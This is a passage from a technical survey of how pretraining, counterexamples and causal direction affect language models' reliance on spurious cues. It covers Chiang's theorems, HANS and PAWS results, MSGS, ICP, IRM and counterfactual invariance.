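In "Shares in ___ fell on Monday", a pretrained language model should give high probabilities to company names. These probabilities indicate that the gap holds an organisation's name, even if that name never appears in the labelled data. They depend only on the context, so they stay the same when the word in the gap changes. A classifier that uses these probabilities instead of the word therefore keeps its accuracy when the word no longer predicts the label.

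#### The two theorems

Theorem 1 compares how much Π and the cue word reveal about the label. The measure is mutual information, I(A;B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If the model estimates Π perfectly, then

$$I(\Pi;Y) \geq I(X_1;Y)$$

The proof has three steps. Π contains everything the context reveals about the cue word, so given Π, the word and the context are independent. The context determines the label, so given Π, the word adds nothing about the label either. The uncertainty that remains given Π is then the same as the uncertainty given both Π and the word, which cannot be greater than the uncertainty given the word alone:

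$$H(Y\mid\Pi)=H(Y\mid X_1,\Pi)\leq H(Y\mid X_1)$$

An informative feature can still be hard to learn from. Theorem 2 therefore shows that some learning method can use Π about as easily as the cue. The method estimates from the labelled data how often each word goes with each label, then averages these rates using the probabilities in Π:

$$h(y\mid\Pi)=\sum_{x_1}P(y\mid x_1)\,\Pi(x_1)$$

Suppose that 90% of comments with a certain word are hateful, compared with 10% of those without it. If the context gives the word a probability of 30%, the method predicts a 34% chance that the comment is hateful (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). With n labelled examples, the method's expected distance from the final version it approaches as n grows shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as for a classifier that uses the cue. Its final loss is no higher than that of the cue classifier, and it is linear in Π.

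These theorems assume that the context determines the label, which limits what they cover. The assumption holds for "Titanic" in "Titanic is great", where the remaining words make the reviewer's opinion clear. It fails for "not" in "The film is not good", because the sentence without that word would give the wrong label. The theorems also don't cover word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences rather than a word that pretraining can mask. Chiang relaxes the assumption in two further theorems, which depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

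Theorem 1 also concerns average information, so it does not ensure that Π indicates the right label on every counterexample. For example, a masked-word model might well expect "performances" after "lackluster". If "performances" is associated with praise in the labelled data, Π could then mislead a classifier much as the word itself would.

#### From the theorems to ordinary fine-tuning

Chiang acknowledges that the theorems apply to a classifier given the probabilities in Π, whereas in practice developers fine-tune the entire model on unmasked text. Chiang conjectures that the model's internal representation still contains the information in Π, but has no proof that a network will use it instead of the cue.

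A second difficulty is that a pretrained model can predict every word in the text, not only the cue. Its prediction for another word may depend on the cue and be more informative about the label than Π. The model could then rely on the cue again, indirectly.

The source of the pretraining text also matters. Theorem 1 requires the probabilities that hold in the task's own data, but BERT learned its probabilities from books and Wikipedia. Chiang suggests this mismatch could explain why further pretraining on a task's unlabelled text often helps.

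#### The toy experiment

Chiang first tested the idea on artificial data in which the context takes one of 500 values. The label is negative for half of the values and positive for the other half. The cue always matches the label for 460 of the values and is random for the remaining 40, so it matches 96% of the time overall.

A perfect Π would also allow 96% accuracy here, but it carries more information than the cue, about 0.92 bits compared with 0.76. Π gives each cue value a probability of 50% where the cue is random, so it identifies the contexts in which the cue is useless, which can't be done from the cue alone.

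Networks without pretraining stayed at the cue's accuracy for a while before they learned the remaining cases. The table shows how many training steps two-layer linear networks needed to reach a stable 100% accuracy, averaged over 25 runs:

| Context values | Accuracy of the cue | Steps without pretraining | Steps with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 691 | 614 |
| 100 | 96% | 945 | 689 |
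| 500 | 96% | 1,953 | 857 |
| 500 | 90% | 1,279 | 657 |
| 500 | 75% | 772 | 501 |
| 500 | 50% | 392 | 407 |

In pretraining, the cue was hidden and the first layer learned to predict it from the context. Pretraining saved the most steps when the cue was strong and the context had many values, and saved none when the cue was useless. To make the comparison fair, Chiang gave the cue its own connection to the first layer's output, with weights of the same average size as the pretrained ones. With pretraining, the weights on the cue still stopped growing after a few steps. Without it, they grew fastest at the start, and the network reached 100% accuracy only after the weights on the 40 difficult context values overtook the weights on the cue.

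These networks all eventually learned the task, so the experiment measures how long the cue delays learning. It does not show that pretraining changes which feature a network relies on when training stops early or data run out.

#### The masking experiment

Chiang ran a more realistic test on two language tasks. In named entity recognition, a model finds the names in a sentence and classifies them as people, places or organisations. The cues are the names themselves, which a model can memorize. Chiang replaced the names in the test sentences with names from another dataset. In hate speech detection, the cues are inoffensive identity terms such as "woman" and "gay". Chiang kept only the hateful training examples that contained such a term, because a model without pretraining showed little bias when trained on the full dataset.

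Chiang then pretrained networks with BERT-base's architecture on the training text of each task and varied which words could be masked. If the account is right, a model pretrained with the cue never masked should learn less about how the context predicts the cue, and should rely on the cue more after fine-tuning. As a control, Chiang pretrained another model with an equal number of randomly chosen words never masked.

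The results below are averages over five runs. F1 combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of actual names that the model finds. The last column shows how often the model classified harmless comments containing an identity term as hateful.

| Pretraining | F1, original names | F1, unseen names | False positives, identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.7 | 46.3% |
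| Ordinary masking | 74.2 | 56.5 | 25.1% |
| Random words left unmasked | 72.7 | 56.5 | 25.7% |
| Cue words left unmasked | 72.9 | 53.2 | 32.5% |
| Cue words deleted | 69.8 | 56.7 | 21.7% |

Leaving the cues unmasked lowered F1 on unseen names from 56.5 in the control to 53.2 and raised false positives from 25.7% to 32.5%. F1 on the original names hardly changed, so the difference is not a general loss of quality. This is good evidence that predicting a cue from its context reduces the model's reliance on that cue.

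But most of the benefit of pretraining remained when the cues were unmasked. False positives fell by 20.6 points with the control and by 13.8 points with the cues visible, so masking the cues accounts for about a third of the improvement. For unseen names, it accounts for about a fifth. Pretraining must also help in other ways, perhaps by making the rest of the context easier to use. The model without pretraining also got some benefit from it, because all the models used BERT's pretrained word embeddings, which represent each token as a list of numbers.

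### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. Besides the 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap in MultiNLI, they counted 247 question pairs in the Quora training set (about 0.07% of the total) that use the same words but differ in meaning. They suspected that pretrained models can generalize from such small groups of counterexamples, while models trained from scratch cannot.

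To test this, they ranked the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every pretrained model. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of random examples did not change accuracy on HANS, so the loss came from the kind of example removed and not from the smaller dataset.

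Removing 6.4% took out about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap also seem to help a model. This result is the strongest evidence for the account, and it also shows a limit of pretraining. The models had processed up to 160 gigabytes of text, but most still followed the overlap rule when the labelled data had no counterexamples.

#### The weak results on PAWS

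Pretraining did not help on PAWS, even though the Quora data also contain counterexamples. Tu and colleagues argue that this is because these counterexamples are harder to learn from. When they fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but the models had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with all the examples.

PAWS sentences are harder than HANS sentences. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more layers of grammatical structure. BERT and RoBERTa made more errors on the longer and more complex PAWS sentences. If thousands of direct examples leave models short of 90%, the 247 in the Quora data are unlikely to be enough. The need for more examples on PAWS fits the idea from Lovering and colleagues that features which are harder to extract need more counterexamples.

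#### Longer fine-tuning

Learning from counterexamples also takes time. BERT-base reached its full accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples after about three epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth epoch. The loss on MultiNLI counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off could therefore miss much of the gain. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and then chose the epoch with the best ordinary accuracy. They credit the longer training for the difference between their 62.5% on HANS and the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues had reported for BERT-base.

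The pretrained models learned the cue first and the exceptions later, as simplicity bias predicts. Their accuracy also rose on counterexamples that were not in the training data, so they learned something general from the exceptions. The networks of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, eventually fit the exceptions by memorizing them.

#### Training twice on forgettable examples

If counterexamples matter this much, training more on them should make a model more robust. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found a way to do this without knowing the cue in advance. They call a training example forgettable if a model classifies it correctly and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. Such examples are easy to record during ordinary training.

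Weak models were the best at finding useful examples. The researchers trained a small network that represents each sentence by the average of its word embeddings and ignores word order. For this network, 63,390 MultiNLI examples were forgettable, about 16% of the data. In the full dataset, words such as "not" and "never" appear in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, they appear in 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other pairs, so the negation cue was almost absent.

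They then fine-tuned BERT-base on the full dataset for three epochs and on the forgettable examples alone for three more. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second round used the same number of random examples instead, HANS accuracy was only 63.6%. On PAWS, the method raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, with large differences between runs. Training only on forgettable examples worked badly, so the model still needed the full data first.

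The method's gain on HANS does not prove that BERT learned the core feature. In the forgettable MultiNLI examples, non-entailed pairs have slightly more word overlap than entailed ones, the reverse of the pattern in the full dataset. A model could learn from this that high overlap means "not entailed", which would raise its score on the non-entailed half of HANS and lower it on the entailed half. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy on entailed pairs fell less than with competing methods, so a reversed cue is probably not the main cause of the gain.

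Their BERT-base model started at 62.9% on HANS, apparently after three epochs of fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues got about the same score with many more epochs, so other training settings must also affect it.

### From representing a feature to preferring it

The removal experiment changed only the labelled data. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied both the labelled data and the pretraining data. They pretrained three RoBERTa models on each of four amounts of text (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words) and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

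MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every negative sentence has neither. For example, "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" is positive. A model can classify the training data perfectly using either the verb form or the word "the". The test sentences show which one it uses, because those with an "-ing" main verb do not contain "the".

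The score is a correlation between −1 and 1. A model that always follows the grammatical feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. Separate control tasks, in which only one feature predicted the label, tested whether a model could learn that feature at all.

Most models passed the controls, even with little pretraining, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. When a grammatical feature and a surface feature both fitted the data, all 12 smaller models relied mostly on the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base regularly favored the grammatical feature, and even it often used the surface one. A model can therefore learn to represent a grammatical feature with much less pretraining than it needs to favor that feature. The preference for grammatical features appeared between 1 billion and 30 billion words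 of pretraining, although RoBERTa-base also learned from a wider range of sources.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples at which models switched to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
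| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly switched at 0% |

Pretraining and counterexamples can thus partly replace each other. The last row also qualifies Tu and colleagues' conclusion. When the surface feature was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammatical feature without any counterexamples, even though "the" predicted the label perfectly. But when the surface feature was title case, models relied on it much more than on grammar.

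The core features in MSGS are much simpler than entailment, which also requires knowledge of meaning and of the world. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer features as complex as entailment. That would explain why RoBERTa-large could ignore overlap only with the help of counterexamples.

#### Later tests, including decoder models

Most current language models are decoder models, which predict each token from the tokens before it, so Chiang's theorems do not apply to them directly. If a review opens with "Titanic", a decoder model predicts that word with no context, and its prediction cannot reflect the reviewer's opinion. The theorems would apply only if the words before the cue determined the label.

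Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report scores on six MSGS tasks for decoder models from a 2023 competition to train models on at most 100 million words. Llama 2, a decoder model trained on trillions of words, averaged −0.24, against −0.37 for RoBERTa-base. Both preferred surface features on average, so training on far more text did not by itself produce a consistent preference for grammar. Llama 2 scored 0.93 on one task where the surface feature was the word "the" and −0.77 on another. Two models trained within the competition's limits averaged higher than Llama 2, at 0.10 and 0.24, which suggests that architecture and training methods matter as well as the amount of text.

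These scores also cast some doubt on the earlier finding. On the task that pairs "-ing" verbs with "the", RoBERTa-base scored −0.95, although in 2020 it had usually generalized by grammar when the cue was "the". The competition removed test sentences containing words that were not in its small training corpus, and its fine-tuning settings may have differed from those used in 2020. Because the model's preference changed this much between two versions of the test, it is not a fixed property of the pretrained model.

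*CxMP* (2026) tested how well models understand sentence constructions at successive points in pretraining, without fine-tuning. The models first answered at random, then followed shallow rules, and finally gave more accurate answers. This order resembles the one Warstadt and colleagues found, but it appeared within pretraining itself. Larger models had smaller biases.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of further training large language models, one that uses example answers and two that use human-style preferences. On tasks such as mathematical reasoning, they made either 10% or 90% of the training data spurious. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and no method was best in every case. Pretraining evidently does not make such models immune to spurious cues in later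 training data. But the study did not vary pretraining, so its results cannot show whether Chiang's account or that of Tu and colleagues is correct.

### A contrary result from image models

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. This seems to contradict Tu and colleagues, who found better results on rare training patterns but no extrapolation to unseen ones.

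The theory behind the rule concerns a linear classifier. If training starts from the weights w_init and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The fine-tuned weights are the sum of a term that depends only on the fine-tuning data and the part of the starting weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. In a classifier with one weight per word, a word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data keeps its pretrained weight, while a cue that occurs often gets the weight that best fits the labelled data, regardless of its starting value.

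The two-environment example shows the same limit. All four combinations of cue and core feature occur in the pooled training data, and the best predictor for those data follows the cue. Pretraining does not change which predictor has the lowest loss. Chiang's theorems avoid this problem because they assume that the context fully determines the label.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues added a colour tint to photographs so that it predicted the label in training but not at test. Pretrained models were hardly more robust to this than models trained from scratch, but pretraining helped a great deal when a random tint appeared only at test.

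Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count as robustness only the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Tu and colleagues report raw accuracy on HANS, and their pretrained models were also much better on MultiNLI. Some of the gain on HANS may therefore come from the models being better overall. Tu and colleagues make a similar claim when they attribute the gain to better generalization within the minority groups.

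The findings on extrapolation are harder to reconcile. After the counterexamples were removed, non-entailed pairs with high overlap were a new kind of input, and pretraining gave little help with them. In MSGS, however, RoBERTa-base sometimes chose correctly on combinations it had never seen in fine-tuning. Whether pretraining helps with unseen combinations seems to depend on the feature. The linear theorem cannot resolve this difference, because fine-tuning a deep network also changes its features, and the starting weights can affect which of several good solutions it finds.

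### Two stages and a test to separate them

Chiang's account and that of Tu and colleagues are compatible on most of the evidence. Pretraining makes information from the context easier to use, and counterexamples in the fine-tuning data then favour that information over the cue. If both stages matter, one would expect the trade-off that Warstadt and colleagues measured. The masking experiment also fits, because its harmless comments were a random sample and so probably included some with identity terms, which are counterexamples.

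The two accounts lead to different predictions when the fine-tuning data contains no counterexamples. If the substitute for the cue is enough by itself, a model that learned to predict the cue should still rely on it less than a model that did not. If pretraining works only by making counterexamples more useful, both models should rely on the cue equally.

An experiment could test this with a single-word cue, since word overlap cannot be masked. Researchers would pretrain two copies of a network on the same text, one with the cue masked at the usual rate and one with it always visible. They would fine-tune each copy with 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% counterexamples, then swap the cue in otherwise identical test sentences and count how often the prediction changes. A difference between the copies at 0% would support the idea that Chiang's mechanism works without counterexamples. A difference that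 appeared only with counterexamples would mean the substitute matters because it helps the model learn from them. If the copies never differed but both improved with counterexamples, the benefit of pretraining would have to come from something other than predicting the cue.

Chiang varied the masking, while Warstadt and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples and the amount of text. Neither study varied both masking and counterexamples. An experiment on decoder models would need a different way to keep the model from learning to predict the cue, such as leaving that token out of the pretraining loss.

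## When the label causes the text

ICP searches for direct causes of the label, but in an anticausal task the text contains none. A reviewer forms an opinion of a film before writing about it, so even the words that express the opinion most clearly are effects of it. ICP can therefore fail on such a task even if the core feature is equally reliable in every environment.

### Independent mechanisms

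Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, asked how the direction of cause and effect changes what a learner can do. Their simplest case has a cause C, an effect E and a noise variable N that is independent of C:

$$E=\varphi(C,N)$$

The function φ and the noise together determine P(E|C), the distribution of the effect for each value of the cause, which they call the mechanism. Their main assumption is that the mechanism and P(C) contain no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, the process that splices genetic sequences may work in much the same way in two species whose genomes have different statistics.

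The independence assumed between P(C) and P(E|C), where C is the cause and E the effect, usually does not hold between P(E) and P(C|E). Both of these depend on P(C) and on the mechanism that produces E from C, so a change in P(C) tends to alter both. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a formal version of this asymmetry, in which a measure of dependence is zero in the causal direction and strictly positive in the other.

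In a causal task, the text X is the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism. The relation between text and label should then stay the same when a new source supplies different texts. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) follows from it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

With handwritten digits, the label causes the image, because a person intends to write a 7 and then draws it. If sevens become rarer but people still write them the same way, an ambiguous mark is less likely to be a 7 than before. This is label shift, in which the frequency of each label changes while the distribution of text (or images) for each label stays the same.

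Models can also fail on causal tasks. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model trained on limited data may learn a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common but may be wrong where new inputs are common. Simplicity bias can therefore cause errors even if P(Y|X) never changes. Their analysis also assumes that text and label have no hidden common cause, but such causes are one source of token cues.

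### How language tasks divide

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sorted common language tasks by asking which of the two variables came first and whether people produced the other from it:

| Direction | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Causal | Summarization, parsing, tagging, turning data into text, information extraction |
| Anticausal | Sentiment of reviews, attributes of an author |
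| Depends on the data | Translation, question answering, question generation, style transfer, classifying a writer's intent |

Some tasks, such as question answering, have a causal direction that depends on how the dataset was built. For SQuAD, annotators read a passage and wrote a question about it, so predicting the answer is anticausal. The same task is causal in Natural Questions, where annotators added answers to existing search queries.

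#### Testing the principle on translations

Researchers developed the principle for physical processes, so it might not hold for language. Jin and colleagues tested it on six sets of translated sentences for which they knew the original language. If the principle holds, describing the originals and then the translations given the originals should take fewer bits than describing the translations first and then the originals given the translations. They estimated the number of bits with neural language and translation models.

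The causal order took fewer bits in five of the six sets. For English sentences translated into Spanish, it took about 2,080 kilobits, against 2,427 for the reverse order. For French sentences translated into English, the causal order took more, at 759 kilobits against 703. That set had only 16,000 pairs, and Jin and colleagues also suggest that shared grammar and meaning may obscure the difference between the two orders. They knew of no established way to calculate statistical significance for these results.

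#### What unlabelled text can add

The principle also predicts when semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to a labelled training set, can help. Unlabelled texts reveal only P(X). In a causal task, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so unlabelled texts should not help. In an anticausal task, texts with different labels may form separate clusters, and unlabelled texts can show where the clusters lie. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) makes the more cautious claim that unlabelled data can help in principle.

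Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results on predicting numbers. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they judged anticausal (p = 0.016) and had no significant effect on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). They classified the datasets themselves, and a test on nine datasets could easily miss a small effect.

For language, Jin and colleagues collected 105 published comparisons with and without unlabelled data. They also collected 33 on domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one source learns from a small labelled set from another. The principle predicts larger gains from domain adaptation on causal tasks, because the relation between text and label should carry over. Both differences went in the predicted direction:

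| Method | Mean gain, causal tasks | Mean gain, anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

On causal tasks, the gain from unlabelled data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points, about a hundred times its mean. The two groups also contain different kinds of task, so something other than causal direction could explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have worked harder on some tasks than on others and that the published results may be a biased selection.

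They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added errors to whichever version was to be the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the two causal tasks and by 38.0 points in both anticausal ones. But the semi-supervised method trained the model to remove errors, which the anticausal tasks also required, so it may have suited those tasks for reasons unrelated to the principle.

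Pretraining can help on causal tasks without contradicting the principle. Quora Question Pairs is a causal task because its labels record judgements of existing questions, and pretraining made BERT-base more accurate on it in the experiments by Tu and colleagues. Unlabelled text can teach a model to represent language, which helps it learn any relation from limited labelled data.

### One dataset, two directions

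The causal direction can be unclear even for a single set of texts. A film review may come with the reviewer's own star rating, which records an opinion the reviewer held before writing, so predicting the rating from the text is an anticausal task. The task becomes causal if the labels come instead from annotators who read the same review and judge its sentiment.

If someone changed "brilliant" to "dreadful" throughout a review, an annotator would probably choose a different label, but a label recording whether the reviewer liked the film would stay the same. The two labels agree for most reviews, so the dataset looks the same whichever one it contains.

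Researchers also classify similar tasks differently. Grunenwald and colleagues treat predicting a news article's topic as a causal task, because the content determines the category. They treat predicting a film's genre from its description as anticausal, because the genre shapes the wording. But a news topic can also shape the wording, as when a journalist sets out to cover sport. Veitch and colleagues treat a similar task, predicting whether a reviewed product has the tag "Clothing", as anticausal.

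Jin and colleagues recommend that dataset makers record the direction when they collect the data. They also suggest inferring an unknown direction from description lengths, but that method would have given the wrong answer for one of their six sets of translations.

### Changing the class proportions

The two-environment example can also be made anticausal, with the label producing a core feature that matches it 80% of the time. If half the texts in each environment are positive, the data have the same distribution as when the core feature causes the label. ICP therefore again keeps both the empty set and the core feature, and returns their intersection, which is empty.

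Now suppose that 90% of the texts in the second environment are positive. Each label produces the core feature as before, but the chance that a text is positive changes:

| Core feature | First environment, 50% positive | Second environment, 90% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 50% | 90% |
| Positive | 80% | 97.3% |
| Negative | 20% | 69.2% |

These numbers follow from Bayes' rule. A positive core feature is four times as common in positive texts as in negative ones, so observing it multiplies the odds of a positive label by four. In the first environment the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. In the second they go from 9:1 to 36:1, or 97.3%. A negative core feature divides the odds by four, so in the second environment they fall to 9:4, or 69.2%.

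ICP now rejects every set of features. It rejects the core feature alone, although the process that produces that feature has not changed. It rejects the empty set because the proportion of positive labels differs between the environments. It also rejects both sets that contain the cue. When the cue is negative, for example, the chance of a positive label is 5% in the first environment and 75% in the second.

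When the core feature causes the label, a change in class proportions can have the opposite effect. In the causal version of the example, the proportions changed because the core feature became positive more often, which allowed ICP to find it. In the anticausal version, the change acts directly on the label, which ICP's assumptions rule out.

#### Why IRM depends on stable proportions

IRM requires only that one classifier be best in every environment, not that a feature cause the label. When half the texts in each environment are positive, the core feature meets this condition in either causal direction, so IRM selects it as before.

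When 90% of the second environment is positive, the best classifier based on the core feature differs between environments. The best classifier that ignores the text also differs, because it should predict a 50% chance of a positive label in the first environment and 90% in the second. The core feature and the cue can occur in four combinations, and no way of grouping these combinations keeps each group's chance of a positive label the same in both environments. So no representation satisfies IRM's constraint if the classifier can assign any probability to each group.

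IRMv1 fails differently. Its penalty checks only whether rescaling the model's scores would lower the loss, so a model that always gives the core feature's label 80% probability has zero penalty. With balanced classes, no small change to this model lowers the loss while keeping the penalty at zero. When 90% of the examples in the second environment are positive, some small changes that bring in the cue do both, so the IRMv1 objective favors using the cue.

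Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM beat ERM on their anticausal film-genre task. However, they kept the classes balanced in every environment and name label shift as a limitation, so this result does not show what would happen if class proportions changed.

One remedy is to weight the training examples so that both labels are equally common in every environment. This restores the balanced case and is easy to do because the training labels are known, but it does not determine what to predict in a new environment. If 90% of the new texts are positive, following the core feature is right 80% of the time, while always answering "positive" is right 90%.

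Sometimes a developer can estimate the new class proportions from unlabelled texts. In the example, 80% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones have a positive core feature. If 74% of the new texts have one, the share p of positive texts must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, so p is 0.9. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the general form of this calculation. It works only if P(X|Y) has not changed and different class proportions always produce different distributions of text.

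### Comparing features given the label

For an anticausal task, a better test than ICP's checks whether a feature has the same distribution given the label in every environment. The core feature passes because it is positive in 80% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones, whatever the class proportions, but the cue fails because it is positive in 95% of positive texts in one environment and 75% in the other. A word that is equally common under both labels in every environment would also pass, so researchers have to check separately that a feature predicts the label.

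This test needs several environments, but counterfactual invariance can guide training with only one. This condition, from Veitch and colleagues, requires the prediction to stay the same when an irrelevant property Z, such as a film's genre, changes. Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally written text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what the condition implies for ordinary data.

In an anticausal task, such as predicting a film review's star rating, the text can be divided into three parts according to its causal links to the label and to another attribute, Z, such as the film's genre. One part, such as the word "excellent", does not depend on Z. Another, such as a comedy actor's name, depends on Z but not on the label. The third depends on both, and "hilarious" may belong here because it suggests both a comedy and praise. A counterfactually invariant model uses only the part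 that does not depend on Z.

The dashed link between Z and the label can come from confounding, where they share an unobserved cause, or from selection, where both affect which examples enter the dataset. For instance, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. The association is "purely spurious" if, given Z and the part of the text that does not depend on Z, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

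A counterfactually invariant model f must then satisfy one of these conditions:

| Causal structure | Further assumptions | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | None | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| Causal | No selection, though confounding is possible | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Causal | No confounding, though selection is possible, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

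The choice matters in the two-environment example, where Z is the cue. In the pooled training data with balanced classes, the core feature is positive in 71% of texts with a positive cue and 29% of texts with a negative one, because both features follow the label. Requiring a model's predictions to be independent of the cue would rule out using the core feature. Among positive texts alone, the core feature is positive 80% of the time whether the cue is positive or negative, so it meets the condition for an anticausal task.

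These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They compare whole distributions, so a model could meet them while changing its prediction for individual texts, as long as the changes cancel out. They also require someone to name and record the irrelevant property, or a good substitute for it.

#### Training with the conditions

Veitch and colleagues added each condition to BERT's training as a penalty. The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, either overall or separately for each label.

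In one test, researchers added a random mark to clothing reviews by changing "the" and "a", for example replacing "the" with "thexxxxx". They selected reviews so that the mark correlated with the rating. The task is anticausal because the rating shaped the review. When they switched the mark in test reviews, the model trained with separate penalties for each label changed 1.4% of its predictions. The lowest rate with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and that penalty lowered ordinary accuracy when it was strong enough to reduce these changes.

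In a second test, the irrelevant property was sentiment, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The overall penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps on the causal task of predicting helpful votes, but more sensitive on the anticausal task of predicting the "Clothing" tag. The penalty that matched the causal structure also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed at test time.

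The researchers also used MultiNLI, which they treated as anticausal, with the presence of negation words as Z. The penalty given the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The overall penalty did not improve accuracy on the worst combination. When the penalty given the label was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, and the worst group's accuracy fell to zero.

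#### The limits of the guarantee

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss among such models in a new environment. For anticausal tasks, the environments must have the same causal diagram and class proportions, so the proof does not cover label shift. Only the association from confounding or selection may change. For causal tasks, that association must also be purely spurious, and if there is confounding, the proof requires a further assumption about how the text affects the label.

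The best invariant model can perform worse than other models because it ignores words such as "hilarious", even if they indicate a favourable opinion in every environment. The proof that an invariant model has the best worst-case performance requires the association to be purely spurious, so that such words add no useful information.

### Noise in the core feature

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) studied when an ordinary predictor uses a feature that neither causes the label nor results from it. In their causal model, a hidden variable affects both the core feature x₁ and another feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label. In their anticausal model, the hidden variable affects the label, which produces x₁, and another hidden property, which produces x₂.

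Linear regression gives each feature a weight. If every coefficient is 1 and every source of variation has a variance of 1, the formulas give these weights with unlimited data:

| Model | Weight on core feature | Weight on other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, exact measurements | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Causal, noisy core feature | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Causal, both features noisy | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Anticausal, exact measurements | 0.63 | 0.13 |
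| Anticausal, noisy core feature | 0.45 | 0.18 |

In the causal model, the regression uses the other feature only when noise hides part of the core feature, because the other feature then helps to estimate the hidden part. Adding noise to the other feature makes it less useful and moves some weight back to the core feature.

In the anticausal model, the regression uses both features even with exact measurements of them. The core feature predicts the label imperfectly, because people with the same opinion write different reviews, and the other feature adds information through the hidden variable. A learner with no preference for simple features would also use both. This supports the invariance explanation for anticausal tasks.

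Text has no measurement error in the usual sense, but Kaushik and colleagues suggest that an imperfect representation learned from limited data has a similar effect. If so, better pretraining could reduce noise in the core feature and therefore reliance on cues. It could in principle remove that reliance in a causal task, but some would remain in an anticausal task.

#### Replacing words in the training data

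To test the idea on text, Kaushik and colleagues used training examples in which people had marked or edited the words that determined the label. They replaced either these words or the remaining words with random ones, trained new models, and tested them on reviews from the same source and from Yelp. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced all the words of one kind in film reviews:

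| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Words that determined the label | about −11 | −28.7 |
| Linear classifier | All other words | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Words that determined the label | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

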